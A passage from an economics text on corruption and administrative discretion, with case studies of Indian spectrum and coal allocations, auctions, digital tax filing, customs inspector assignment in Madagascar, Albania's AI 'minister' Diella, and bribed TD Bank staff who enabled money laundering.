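The Delhi agents charged a man who couldn't drive about Rs 63 more than one who could, while learning to drive cost about Rs 1,800. Some men would learn for their own safety, but the agents' prices gave them almost no reason to, so payment destroyed the screening of drivers. Angelucci and Russo's argument for tolerating collusive bribes doesn't fit this case, because in their example unqualified applicants pay the permit's full value and qualified ones pay nothing.

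By contrast, a man without proof of residence had to pay about Rs 1,285 more, if he could find an agent willing to help, so most people who could easily get the document had reason to do so. Hardly any agent could get around the 30-day wait at any price.

If unqualified applicants can't buy an approval, bribes are only a tax on qualified ones. A good driver in Delhi who had all his papers and still hired an agent was paying this kind of tax. But the same agents also got licenses for people who couldn't drive, so whether a payment was a tax or defeated the screening depended on who was paying and which rule was involved.

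When a file can't show whether a requirement was met, a government can protect the requirement by testing the results independently, as the researchers did in Delhi. If a supervisor had retested ten license holders from the comparison group, about six would probably have failed the basic questions.

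## Auctions or official discretion after India's 2G scandal, from 2008

An official who has to choose among qualified firms when there aren't enough licenses for all of them is harder to check than a driving examiner, whose decision a supervisor can test by retesting the driver. India abolished most industrial licensing in 1991, but its officials still chose which firms got radio spectrum, the frequencies that mobile networks use. In January 2008 they issued 122 telecom licenses at a price set in 2001, and the legal fight over that decision has not ended.

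### First come, first served

A license for the whole country cost Rs 16.58 billion and came with spectrum for second-generation (2G) phones. *Issue of Licences and Allocation of 2G Spectrum* (2010), a report by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), describes the procedure. The telecom department recorded the date of each application and was supposed to serve applicants in that order. A successful applicant received a letter of intent, had 15 days to meet its conditions, and could then get the license and apply for spectrum.

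The department had said it would accept applications until October 1, 2007, but later considered only those that had arrived by September 25. It also let firms move up the queue by quickly meeting the conditions in the letter of intent. Suppose firm A applied in March and firm B in September, and officials then decide to rank them by who pays first. If someone has warned B, it will have the money ready and go ahead of A. A queue therefore limits officials' discretion only if they can't change its rules after firms have applied.

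The CAG also found that 85 of the 122 licenses had gone to ineligible applicants, some of which had hidden facts or submitted fictitious documents. Six companies new to telecoms received spectrum in 81 service areas by January 2009, but by the end of that year none had launched the services their licenses required.

The department had some support for not holding an auction. In August 2007 the telecom regulator, TRAI, had advised against auctioning 2G spectrum. But TRAI also said that the 2001 fee was no longer realistic and that the market should perhaps reset it.

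### Four estimates of the loss

To estimate how much the state had lost, the CAG looked at what firms had offered or paid for similar rights.

| Evidence | Implied value of a nationwide license, Rs billion | Implied total loss, Rs billion |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of shares in Swan Telecom | 78 | 577 |
| An offer by S Tel, an applicant | 88 | 674 |
| Sale of shares in Unitech's telecom company | 91 | 696 |
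| The 2010 auction of third-generation (3G) spectrum | 168 | 1,766 |

(The totals also cover 35 approvals for existing operators to use a second mobile technology, and extra spectrum that operators received beyond their contracts.)

In late 2007 S Tel offered an extra Rs 138 billion over ten years, worth about Rs 88 billion at the time, and said it would raise the offer if others bid. The department objected that the offer came with unacceptable conditions and that S Tel had later withdrawn it. The CAG replied that S Tel withdrew the offer only in March 2010, when its rivals already had licenses and were building networks.

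The share sales are weaker evidence than they look. Telenor, a Norwegian operator, paid Rs 61 billion for 67 percent of Unitech's telecom company, which values the whole company at Rs 91 billion. But the CAG describes the money as capital for the business. If all of it went into the company, the Rs 91 billion includes Telenor's cash, and the company was worth only about Rs 30 billion before the deal, which is still nearly twice the license fee.

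The largest estimate caused the most argument. The department said the 3G price did not apply to the first block of 2G spectrum a new operator received. The Hindu reported that Kapil Sibal, then telecom minister, called the CAG's projection "utterly erroneous", while the CAG said it stood by its report. Firstpost points out that the CAG never adopted the largest figure as its final opinion. The report calls any such loss "presumptive" and accepts that the amount is debatable.

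In November 2012 the government auctioned some of the disputed 2G spectrum, raising about Rs 94 billion against a target of Rs 280 billion. Nobody bid for Delhi or Mumbai. The weak result suggests the 3G price was too high a benchmark, though by then the market was more crowded and many operators had large debts. An auction in February 2014, which included more valuable frequencies, raised about Rs 612 billion. All four of the CAG's methods suggest the 2008 fee was too low, but none gives a reliable figure for the loss.

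### Illegal licenses, but no convictions

In February 2012 India's Supreme Court canceled all 122 licenses, which it said the government had issued in a "totally arbitrary and unconstitutional" manner. Governance Now's *SC scraps 122 2G spectrum licences granted under Raja's tenure* (2012) reports that the court also imposed fines of Rs 50 million each on three companies that had sold shares after getting their licenses. The license holders could keep operating for four months while the government prepared an auction, according to DNA (2012).

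The court said the state holds natural resources in trust for the public, and suggested that a fair, well-publicized auction was perhaps the best way to allocate them. The government then had the President ask the court whether the state had to auction every natural resource. In an opinion later that year, the Supreme Court of India (2012) answered that it did not, because a government can have legitimate aims other than revenue. The judges declined to compare the merits of different methods, but said they would strike down any method unfair enough to violate the constitution's guarantee of equality.

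A. Raja, the telecom minister in 2008, resigned in 2010 and later spent 15 months in jail before getting bail. In December 2017 a trial court acquitted him and the other defendants, and held that the prosecution had "miserably failed to prove any charge". Hindustan Times' *Kejriwal acquittal* reports that the Central Bureau of Investigation appealed in 2018, and that the Delhi High Court admitted the appeal only in March 2024. Over the next two years the case came before six benches, and staff had to scan more than 18 trunks of documents. Arguments had still not begun in February 2026, when the court adjourned the case to May 19.

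The acquittals are consistent with the cancellations because the Supreme Court had to decide whether the process was fair, whereas the trial court needed proof that particular people had committed crimes. A license sold too cheaply gives its holder a rent even if nobody paid a bribe for it.

### What an auction does to the rent

The economist Ronald Coase proposed selling radio frequencies in 1959, when the U.S. Federal Communications Commission gave broadcasting licenses away after hearings. He pointed out that people buy and sell land and other scarce things, and argued that officials can't know as much as firms do about what a frequency is worth in each use. One commissioner asked him whether the proposal was a joke. The commission held its first spectrum auction in 1994.

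Indian officials also struggled to judge what spectrum was worth. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), the government expected Rs 350 billion from its 2010 auctions of 3G and wireless broadband spectrum and received about Rs 1,030 billion.

Suppose three firms value a license at 100, 80 and 50. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. The third firm drops out at 50 and the second at 80, so the first wins at a price near 80. The state collects about 80, and the winner gains about 20.

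If officials instead charge a fixed fee of 10, the first firm stands to gain 90 and could pay a bribe of up to that amount. The second firm could pay up to 70. If a corrupt official lets them bid against each other in secret, the first firm wins with a bribe of just over 70.

| How officials allocate the license | State receives | Official receives | Winner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending auction | 80 | 0 | 20 |
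| Fee of 10, no bribe, first firm wins | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Fee of 10, secret bidding in bribes | 10 | 70 | 20 |

The firm that values the license most pays about 80 in both the open auction and the secret one, but in the secret one most of the money goes to the official. An honest queue avoids the bribe and leaves the rent with whichever firm is first in line. If that firm values the license at 50, it can sell out at a profit to the firm that values it most. The license may still end up with that firm through resale, but the state does not get the money.

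Open bidding also gives the state much of what firms might have spent competing for influence. But officials still decide who may bid. If they write conditions that exclude the firm with a value of 80, the winner pays only about 50 rather than 80, so it would pay a bribe of up to 30 for those conditions. The excluded firm can at least read the published conditions and challenge them.

### The case against auctions

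Bidders can cheat the state without an official's help. In the example, the first firm could pay the second 15 to drop out when the bidding reaches 50. The first firm would then win at 50 instead of 80, so each firm would gain 15 and the state would lose 30.

Bidders may be able to collude without meeting. In a German spectrum auction in 1999, each new bid had to be at least 10 percent higher than the last. Mannesmann opened with bids of 18.18 million marks per megahertz on half the blocks and 20 million on the other half. Raising 18.18 by 10 percent gives almost 20, and its rival T-Mobile took this as an offer to split the spectrum at that price. T-Mobile bid 20 million on the cheaper blocks, and the auction ended with each firm holding half.

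Auctions also raise little when there are few serious bidders. When New Zealand auctioned spectrum in 1990, the winner paid the second-highest bid, so one firm that bid NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6.

Firms may bid too much because they don't know what a license is worth. Suppose it is worth 80 to any of three firms, which estimate its value at 50, 90 and 100. The estimates are right on average, but bidding stops at about 90 and the winner loses about 10. Experienced bidders allow for this risk by bidding less than they estimate the license is worth.

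The American company NextWave bid $4.7 billion for licenses in 1996 and went bankrupt two years later, which left the spectrum in dispute for years. Indian operators that had bid heavily in the 1990s fell behind on their payments, and in 1999 the government let them pay a share of their revenue instead. A firm that expects such a rescue has less reason to bid carefully, as with the firms that bid low for Latin American concessions and then asked for better terms.

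In the simplest case, expensive licenses don't raise prices for customers, contrary to another objection to auctions. If a network makes the most money by charging 5 a month, it will charge 5 whether its license cost 10 or 80, because charging more wouldn't recover the license fee. But a firm with large debts may build fewer towers, and some firms may not enter the market.

A government that wants revenue may also sell too little spectrum. With the same three firms, one license sells for about 80. Two licenses sell for about 50 each, or 100 in total, because bidding stops once the third firm drops out. Without a minimum price, three licenses would sell for nothing, so the state earns most by withholding the third, even though a firm values it at 50. Real firms may also bid more to face fewer rivals, and their customers then pay higher prices.

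After the 2012 ruling, the Indian operators' association and Idea Cellular made a similar accusation against the government. According to Vantage Asia, they asked the Supreme Court to make it auction all the spectrum from the canceled licenses, arguing that holding some back created an artificial scarcity and pushed up the minimum prices. Operators have an interest in cheap spectrum, but the arithmetic shows why a government might do what they alleged.

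Finally, the highest bidder may not serve the public best. A phone company may gain little from covering remote villages, even if the villagers would benefit. The government can make coverage a condition of the license. If the extra towers cost each firm 15, the auction price in the example falls from 80 to 65, so the state in effect pays for them. But the state must enforce the condition. The CAG found that the telecom department had failed to collect Rs 6.79 billion in damages and penalties from the six new companies that launched late.

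### Coal blocks

From 1993 the Indian government allotted coal blocks, areas where a company could mine coal for its own power, steel or cement plants. For many blocks, a screening committee of officials chose among the applicants without bidding. The Comptroller and Auditor General estimated in 2012 that private companies had gained about Rs 1.86 trillion as a result.

In August 2014 the Supreme Court held that the coal block allotments were illegal, mainly because the committee had followed no consistent or transparent criteria. The next month it canceled the allotments of 214 of the 218 blocks it had examined. Consistent with its 2012 opinion, the court did not rule that the government should have held auctions. Parliament nonetheless passed a law in 2015 providing for auctions of many of the mines.

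Canceling an approval years later is expensive. Some companies had already built plants that depended on the coal, and Telenor had invested in a telecom company whose licenses the court canceled. Investors in an approved project therefore have to judge whether the approval was lawful, which may be hard. Auctions with clear rules reduce this risk because a court has less reason to reopen them.

### Satellite spectrum without an auction

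The Telecommunications Act of 2023 made auctions the normal way to assign spectrum in India. Its First Schedule lists exceptions, including certain satellite services, for which the government can assign spectrum administratively at a charge it sets.

In October 2024, Reliance Jio, a mobile operator controlled by Mukesh Ambani, asked for satellite spectrum to be auctioned. It argued that satellite internet companies would otherwise have an unfair advantage over mobile networks, which have to bid for their spectrum. Elon Musk, whose company Starlink wanted the government to assign the spectrum administratively, replied that satellite operators share frequencies and that auctioning them would be unprecedented. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) describes the dispute.

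Both companies were arguing for their own interests, but Musk's point matters economically. If several operators can use the same frequencies without much interference, there may be nothing scarce to sell, as when three firms bid for three licenses. Jio is concerned about competition for customers, which the government can address by adjusting the charge.

TRAI recommended in May 2025 that satellite operators pay 4 percent of their adjusted revenue, plus Rs 500 a year for each urban customer. Starlink and Amazon's Kuiper had asked for less than 1 percent and no other charges, according to ETV Bharat's *Digital Communications Commission Approves TRAI Recommendations On Satcom Spectrum* (2026). In early September 2026 the telecom department's highest decision-making body approved most of TRAI's plan, but the department favored 5 percent.

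Financial Express' *Satcom firms may pay 5% AGR spectrum charge* reports that operators would get spectrum for five years, with a possible two-year extension. The charge would fall by one percentage point for operators that met conditions on serving hard-to-reach areas, such as islands and mountains. The department rejected the urban charge, partly because it would be hard to tell urban customers from rural ones. Operators also pay an 8 percent license fee, so an operator with adjusted revenue of Rs 1 billion would owe a total of Rs 130 million a year, or Rs 120 million with the discount.

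A published percentage that applies to every operator gives officials little to sell, but they still decide which areas qualify for the discount and which services fall under the exception. In November 2026 TRAI recommended a new category of company that would run satellite networks for other operators, according to Voice&Data's *TRAI recommends new satellite network licence and spectrum rules* (2026). To get spectrum without an auction for its links to users, such a company would have to show that its partners' services fell within the First Schedule. That classification could be worth a great deal to a company whose rivals have to bid.

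Business Standard's *DoT clears the decks for satellite broadband services in India* (2026) reports that the September plan still needed the Cabinet's approval and that operators needed security clearance before they could launch. In October, Musk accused large business groups of blocking Starlink to protect their monopolies. Government sources denied any discrimination and said Starlink had applied last of the three licensed companies, after Jio and OneWeb. On November 6, Amar Ujala reported that the government had still not settled the spectrum price or the security conditions.

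### What a price cannot decide

Officials can use an auction to sell a scarce right, but not to determine whether an action is safe. India's security agencies, for example, must assess whether a satellite network would expose the country to spying or other threats, and they can't learn this from how much the operator is willing to pay.

Bidding can even favor the more dangerous applicant, such as Guriev's heavily polluting factory. Suppose a discharge permit is worth 40 to a clean factory and 70 to the dirty one, which would do 100 in damage to its neighbors. The dirty factory wins the auction at a price of about 40, so the state gains about 40 and the factory about 30, while the neighbors lose 100.

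Governments can still use auctions after deciding what is safe. For example, they can work out how much pollution a river can take, then auction permits for that amount. The bidding determines which factories can discharge waste, but someone still has to set the limit and measure what comes out of each pipe, and a factory may find it cheaper to bribe the person who measures than to buy enough permits.

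## Digital filing, fixed rules, pay and penalties as remedies

A factory can bribe the person who measures its waste only if the two can strike a deal and that person can change the reading. Many governments hope software will make both harder. An applicant who files online doesn't have to meet an official. The system can take applications in order of arrival, assign each one to an official, and record how long that official keeps it.

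But people write the software, and some of them can usually override it. If the system chooses the inspector, an applicant who wants a friendly one has reason to bribe whoever runs the system. Governments have therefore also used pay, dismissal and criminal law to try to change what officials and applicants stand to lose from a bribe.

### Filing without meeting the official

In Tajikistan, small firms used to take their tax returns to an assigned official, who had to sign each return before it counted. He had a monthly revenue target, which gave him a reason to make firms declare more. He could also take a bribe to help a firm declare less.

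Suppose two firms each owe 50 in tax and the official has to collect 100. He lets the first declare 20 in return for a bribe and makes the second declare 80. If both then file online and declare honestly, each pays 50. The treasury still gets 100, but the first firm pays 30 more in tax and the second 30 less.

Okunogbe and Pouliquen (2022), in *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption*, found a similar pattern among 1,498 small firms in Dushanbe, the capital. In late 2014, a randomly chosen group received training in online filing and help with registration unless they opted out. About a year later, 93 percent of firms in this group had filed online, compared with about 60 percent of the others.

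Firms that switched to online filing because of the program saved 4.7 hours a month, about 40 percent of the time they spent on taxes. On average, taxes and bribes did not clearly change, but the effects differed by the score the tax authority gives each firm for its risk of evasion. Online filing roughly doubled the taxes paid by the riskier half of firms. Taxes paid by the less risky half seemed to fall by about 40 percent, though that estimate could be due to chance, and these firms also appeared to pay fewer bribes.

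Most likely, the riskier firms had been paying collusive bribes and the others extortive ones. One owner said his inspector usually wanted him to declare about twice his actual turnover. But some of the less risky firms may have evaded more tax once an official who knew their business stopped looking at their returns, and the study could not distinguish between these explanations.

The evidence on bribes is rough. The survey asked about them indirectly, giving half the firms a list of four harmless ways of dealing with tax problems and the other half the same list plus "made unofficial payments". Firms said only how many items applied to them, so the gap between the two halves' averages estimates the share that paid. Averages of 1.5 and 1.6, for example, would mean that about 10 percent had paid. Among the less risky firms, the estimate was 14 percent in the comparison group and minus 4 percent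 in the group that got help. A negative share is impossible, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size.

In the group that got help, 22 percent of the riskier firms, which had the most to hide, went back to paper within six months, compared with 9 percent of the other firms. The increase in the riskier firms' taxes shrank by more than half in the second half of the year. When applicants can choose between digital and paper filing, those who collude with officials will therefore tend to stay with paper.

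Replacing in-person filing with digital filing would not be enough if nobody acts on what the system records. Okunogbe, in a World Bank article (2022), says that a tax office may know exactly who owes what, but notices will not keep payments up without credible enforcement.

### Recording delay

If officials take bribes to speed up applications, making them process applications faster should reduce bribery. Mattsson (2025), in *Information Systems, Service Delivery, and Corruption*, tested this in 311 land offices in Bangladesh, about 60 percent of the country's total. New landowners apply to these offices to have the land record changed. The official fee is 1,150 taka (about $14), but applicants estimated the typical bribe at 6,718 taka. The government allows 45 working days to process an application, and without the experiment the offices met that limit for only 56 percent of applications.

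A new digital system already recorded the dates, but nobody used them to judge officials. For up to 16 months, Mattsson sent monthly scorecards to a random half of the offices, with copies to the officials' supervisors. Each scorecard showed how many applications the official had finished on time and how many were overdue, and ranked him against his colleagues.

The scorecards raised the share of applications finished on time by 6 percentage points, but bribes did not fall. Bribes rose by an estimated 15 percent, which could be due to chance, though the data make a fall of more than 4 percent very unlikely. The results differed between offices that were initially faster than the median and those that were slower.

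| | Faster offices | Slower offices |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on time, without scorecards | 69% | 42% |
| Change with scorecards | +1 point | +12 points |
| Typical bribe, without scorecards | 5,455 taka | 6,726 taka |
| Change with scorecards | +2,069 taka | −99 taka |

(The first change for the faster offices and the last one for the slower offices could easily be due to chance. The bribe figures come from a survey of applicants at 112 of the offices.)

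The slower offices sped up but did not take less in bribes. The faster offices did not speed up, and they took 38 percent more. Mattsson suggests that officials limit their bribes to protect their reputations. He reasons that an official has less to fear from a complaint about bribes when his supervisor has just read that he is among the fastest in the country. Mattsson had expected a different result, worked out this explanation afterward, and can't fully rule out others.

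Applicants were also paying for more than speed, since an official who must decide within 45 days can still threaten to say no. On average, applicants said they would pay 2,189 taka to get a decision in seven days, about a third of the typical bribe. When asked why people paid bribes, 65 percent gave answers like "to get the work done", and only 12 percent mentioned faster processing.

### Who assigns the cases

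Importers can't easily arrange a bribe in advance if they don't know which inspector will check their goods. Customs services in more than 100 countries use software called ASYCUDA, which by default assigns import declarations to inspectors at random, taking their workloads into account.

Suppose 2 of a port's 16 inspectors are corrupt, and a corrupt inspector saves an importer 800 in duty. With random assignment, the importer has a one-in-eight chance of getting a corrupt inspector, so he saves 100 on average. If someone in the computer department can always assign him a corrupt inspector, he saves 800. That help is worth up to 700 to the importer, before he pays the inspector.

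*Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) found signs of such a trade in Toamasina, Madagascar's main port. Brokers there file the import declarations, an average of 173 each per half-year. An inspector who clears 6 percent of all declarations should get about 10 of a broker's 173, and is very unlikely to get 40 by chance.

By this test, about 10 percent of declarations involved an inspector and a broker who were paired too often for chance to explain. These declarations carried a higher risk of evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and reported fraud less often. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that the port would have collected 3 percent more tax without the scheme. In any six-month period, the two most corrupt inspectors accounted for 55 percent of the losses.

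Nobody saw the bribes, but later events make an innocent explanation hard to believe. In November 2017 the customs service had GasyNet, an outside company, take over assigning inspectors, and the suspicious pairings of brokers and inspectors almost disappeared. They returned after a few months. Customs computer staff had found a way to stop declarations from reaching GasyNet, and they withheld 7.2 percent of all declarations. Many of these went to inspectors whom the same brokers had favored before. GasyNet discovered this by comparing the declarations it had received with those that had cleared customs.

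Managers would not have detected the scheme from revenue alone, because the most corrupt inspectors collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues. They did so because they had arranged to handle the most valuable shipments. In a separate trial in Madagascar's customs, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) found that giving inspectors better information helped reduce fraud, but that corruption seemed to weaken the effect.

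### What a fixed rule leaves out

Software can also remove discretion that did some good. Manmohan Singh, who had helped end most industrial licensing as finance minister in 1991, faced this problem as prime minister. In a 2011 speech quoted in slides from the IGC (2023), a research center, he said environmental standards had to be enforced without bringing back the license raj.

Regulators can enforce a standard without giving inspectors much power by choosing at random which plants they visit. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested this with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, in an experiment covering 960 industrial plants. The regulator doubled the rate of inspections at some of the plants, but had to assign the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more.

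When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten visits. Duflo and colleagues calculated that these inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

Even inspectors who know little can cut pollution more by choosing which plants to visit than by visiting plants at random. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are very dirty and would each cut their pollution by 100 units if inspected, while the other 90 would each cut it by 5. Ten random visits would reach one very dirty plant on average, for a total cut of 145. If an inspector chose ten plants and only four were very dirty, the cut would be 430. If all ten were, it would be 1,000. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator's information was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

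Random assignment worked well for Gujarat's private auditors, but there it determined which auditor checked each plant. That breaks up close relationships between auditors and plants and loses little knowledge. Choosing the plants at random loses what inspectors know about which ones to check. A regulator can combine staff judgment with random assignment by letting experienced staff choose the plants and then assigning inspectors at random.

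A second approval can also do more harm than the abuse it prevents. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021) studied 600 officials who bought everyday supplies for government offices in Punjab, Pakistan. Government accountants had to approve the payments and could delay them by asking for more documents. An experiment gave some buyers cash for small purchases without advance approval, and limited which documents an accountant could demand.

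These buyers paid about 9 percent less for goods of the same quality. The savings were larger where the accountant tended to leave approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses for good buying had little effect on average and helped only where accountants did not cause delays.

Suppose paper costs 100 when the seller is paid on time, and a buyer who needs no approval adds 5 for himself. If requiring an accountant's approval stops the buyer from taking the 5 but makes the seller wait months to be paid, the seller may charge 115. Letting the buyer purchase without approval then saves about 9 percent, even counting the 5 he takes. This result is less likely to hold for purchases such as bridges or custom software, because an auditor can't easily compare their prices afterward.

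### A job worth keeping

A government that leaves officials some discretion can still give them more to lose. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying them more than they could earn elsewhere. If q is the chance that a bribe leads to dismissal and J is what the job is worth above the next best one, an official who cares only about money refuses a bribe b when

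qJ > b.

Suppose an official earns 6,000 a year, could earn 5,000 elsewhere, and has ten years left before he retires. Ignoring interest, J, the amount he would lose if dismissed, is 10,000. If taking a bribe carries a 20 percent chance of dismissal, it costs him 2,000 on average, so he refuses anything less. But in his last year J is only 1,000, and he will take any bribe over 200. Becker and Stigler therefore suggested a pension that an official loses if he is dismissed. A pension worth 9,000 would keep J at 10,000 in the final year.

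High pay also leads people to spend time and money competing for the post. Becker and Stigler proposed an entrance fee, which works like a bond. If a new official pays 10,000 and gets it back with interest when he retires honestly, he has 10,000 at stake throughout his career, and the government doesn't have to pay him more than the market wage. But few recruits have that much money. A dishonest superior could also demand a bribe from an honest official by threatening to dismiss him.

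Higher pay does little to deter bribery if the chance of dismissal is close to zero. Suppose a job is worth $100,000 more than the next best one, and taking a bribe carries a 0.5 percent chance of losing it. The expected loss is $500, so any larger bribe is worth taking. Customs inspectors in Toamasina, Madagascar, earned about $11,000 a year, 21 times the country's income per person, plus a share of the fines they imposed. Yet only 6 percent of the inspectors Chalendard and colleagues surveyed said that unethical conduct was punished.

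Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) examined what public hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for basic supplies during a crackdown on corruption that began in 1996. Prices fell by about 15 percent in the first months, when officials at every pay level expected close auditing. Better-paid buyers got lower prices only later, when auditing had eased but not stopped. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang found that police in Ghana took more from truck drivers after the government doubled police pay in 2010.

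The prospect of promotion can motivate officials where governments rarely fire anyone. Officials in Bangladesh's land offices almost never lose their jobs, but those who were slow at the start of Mattsson's experiment were 17 percentage points less likely to be promoted in the following year or so if they had received scorecards. That gave them a reason to work faster but not to take less in bribes, which the scorecards didn't measure.

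### Letting the payer go free

The person who paid a bribe is often best placed to expose the official who took it, but has reason to keep quiet if the law punishes both sides. In 2011 Kaushik Basu, then chief economic adviser to India's finance ministry, proposed that people who pay extortive bribes should face no punishment. The official would face a heavier penalty and, if convicted, have to return the bribe.

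Suppose a woman pays a bribe of 1,000 for a permit she is entitled to, and would get the money back if the official were convicted. Reporting him would cost her 200 in time and trouble. If half of such reports lead to a conviction, her expected refund is 500, so she reports him. An official who foresees this and faces a penalty of 5,000 won't ask for the bribe. But if only one report in ten succeeds, her expected refund is 100 and she stays silent. The proposal therefore depends on courts that convict, and places where extortion is common often lack them.

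A citizen who reports a bribe may need the same official next year. *Letting the Briber Go Free* (Abbink, Dasgupta, Gangadharan and Jain, 2014) used a laboratory experiment in India, with participants playing officials and citizens, to test Basu's idea of giving bribe payers immunity. Immunity could reduce demands for bribes considerably, but the effect was weaker when citizens gained little from reporting or when officials could retaliate.

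Immunity for people who pay bribes can also protect those who weren't entitled to what they bought. A driver who bought his license without learning to drive can claim that the official forced him to pay, and a builder who bribed an inspector can threaten to report him unless he keeps his side of the bargain. Courts would have to decide who was entitled to what, and the official's file may not show it.

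India adopted a narrow version of the idea in its 2018 amendments to the Prevention of Corruption Act. The amendments made giving a bribe a crime in its own right, with up to seven years in prison, but exempted anyone who was compelled to pay and reports it to the authorities within seven days. They also removed an older protection for people who, when testifying against an official, admitted paying.

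The reporting deadline weakens the exemption. If a permit takes 30 days, an applicant who pays on the first day has to report the official more than three weeks before he is due to approve it. If she waits until she has the permit, she risks prosecution. Basu wanted the payer to turn against the official once she had the approval, and the deadline makes that difficult.

### Albania's AI minister

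Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, made a much larger claim for software. In September 2025 he gave the title of minister of state for artificial intelligence to Diella, a chatbot that had been helping people use the government's online portal. He said public tenders would become completely free of corruption because technology has no friends and accepts no coffee, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*. He also said the government was not letting Diella make any final decisions.

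AKSHI, the state agency for information technology, built and runs Diella. In December 2025 a court placed the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest. Prosecutors allege that AKSHI officials took bribes to rig tenders for a criminal group, which won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. The case also includes an allegation that suspects kidnapped a technology entrepreneur to make him withdraw from a tender.

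Neither official faced formal charges as of late January 2026, according to the Russian news site Holod, citing a New York Times report. Vanguardia's *Diella, la primera ‘ministra’ en Albania de IA contra la corrupción*, published about a year after Diella's appointment, reports that prosecutors had since charged Karçanaj and two businessmen, one of whom French police arrested in July. Authorities had also frozen more than €40 million in assets.

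In a separate case, prosecutors accused Deputy Prime Minister Belinda Balluku of favoring bidders for road projects, including a €190 million tunnel. Rama dismissed her in February 2026, as European Western Balkans' *Indicted Deputy PM Belinda Balluku dismissed by Rama* (2026) reports. He also proposed a law that would make it harder for courts to suspend ministers.

There is no evidence that anyone used Diella itself to rig a tender. A Croatian satirical website was the source of a story about an AI minister caught stealing, which the speaker of Russia's lower house repeated at a meeting with Vladimir Putin. Diella has had little chance to prevent corruption either. The head of Albania's procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and its technical specifications had only just been finished. The main opposition party has asked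 the Constitutional Court who is responsible for Diella's decisions.

The alleged bribes at AKSHI concerned contracts that people awarded, so the case is little evidence of whether an AI system could judge bids honestly. But Andi Hoxhaj, a law scholar at King's College London, has asked whether Diella's makers could have set it up to let dubious contracts through.

An official who sets the scoring weights after seeing the bids can choose the winner without hiding anything in the code. Suppose a system scores one bid at 100 for price and 40 for experience, and a rival bid at 80 and 90. If price counts for 80 percent of the total, the first bid wins by 88 to 82. If price counts for 60 percent, the second wins by 84 to 76. In both cases, the software applies the same formula to each bid. Publishing the weights before the bids arrive removes most of the official's power to choose the winner,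 whether a person or a machine does the scoring.

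## Bribed staff inside automated bank controls, 2019 to 2026

A scoring formula also depends on the facts people enter into it. When American banks look for money laundering, software checks the transactions, but staff still open the accounts and record who brought in the cash. At TD Bank, the tenth-largest in the United States, criminals paid employees to do these jobs dishonestly.

### What the software leaves to staff

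The Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering, requires banks to report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. At a large bank, software checks transactions against a set of rules. One rule might flag an account that receives a large sum and sends it on the next day. An analyst reviews each alert and decides whether the bank should investigate further or file a report.

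Banks must also report every cash transaction over $10,000, suspicious or not, within 15 days. The report must name the account holder and the person who handed over the cash. Software can fill in the account holder from the bank's records, but the bank relies on the employee at the counter to record who handed over the cash. Staff also check customers' identities, issue cards, lift restrictions, and report odd behavior that doesn't appear in the transaction data.

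Some of these steps are approval chokepoints. For example, nobody can use an account until an employee opens it. A cash report is not a chokepoint, because the deposit goes through regardless of what is in the report. A criminal who pays for a false report does so to avoid later checks.

A launderer who charges clients 1 percent and deposits $300,000 a day through 20 accounts in other people's names earns $3,000 a day. If one truthful report would lead investigators to him and end his business 200 days early, keeping his name off it is worth up to $600,000 to him. Better software may not help much if the report omits his name, because that name may be the only link between the 20 accounts.

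### Da Ying Sze's gift cards

Da Ying Sze's network moved about $474 million through TD Bank between January 2018 and February 2021. He deposited cash in other people's accounts, then took the money out by wire transfer and official bank check. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true when it pleaded guilty, describes a July 2020 visit to a Manhattan branch in which Sze handed over $372,000 in cash while the account holder sat in the background. The bank's report left Sze out and listed its customers as the people making the deposit.

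The bank filed 564 reports that wrongly omitted Sze, covering about $413 million. Only 20 reports on his network's accounts gave any sign that he was involved.

Sze gave branch employees more than $57,000 in gift cards, or about $12 for every $100,000 of the $474 million. If he charged his clients 1 percent, as in the example, he took in about $4.7 million and spent a little over 1 percent of that on gift cards.

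Adeyemo (2024), in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of the Treasury Wally Adeyemo at Press Conference*, said tellers accepted the cards in exchange for filing false or misleading reports. Sze said the cards were meant to keep employees processing his transactions, which is closer to buying an approval. The bribes were collusive on either account, because the rules did not entitle Sze to false reports or to having those transactions processed.

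Sze's network laundered more money at a branch in midtown Manhattan than at any other, according to the FDIC inspector general's release *TD Bank Insider Pleads Guilty to Facilitating $2M in Money Laundering*. Wilfredo Aquino, an assistant manager, handled more of the network's transactions than anyone else at the branch. He processed about 1,680 official checks worth more than $92 million and never named Sze in a cash report, although a colleague had warned him that the activity looked like money laundering. He received gift cards worth over $11,000, or about $6.50 per check and 0.012 percent of the checks' value.

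### Price lists for accounts and cards

Other criminals used TD accounts to move drug money to Colombia, where accomplices withdrew it from cash machines. Five employees opened accounts through which about $39 million left the country. They charged between $50 and $2,500 per account.

Leonardo Ayala, a retail banker in Florida, charged bribes of $700 for a business account, $150 for a personal account and $50 for a debit card, according to American Banker's *How a TD Bank teller laundered millions for $50 bribes*. Between June and November 2023, he issued more than 150 cards to shell companies. He took over $6,000 in bribes and helped move about $5.5 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *TD Bank Insider Sentenced to Prison for Accepting Bribes, Laundering Millions*.

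Ayala also unblocked cards that the bank had restricted because of suspicious activity. If any of a bank's retail employees can lift such a restriction, a criminal needs to bribe only one of them.

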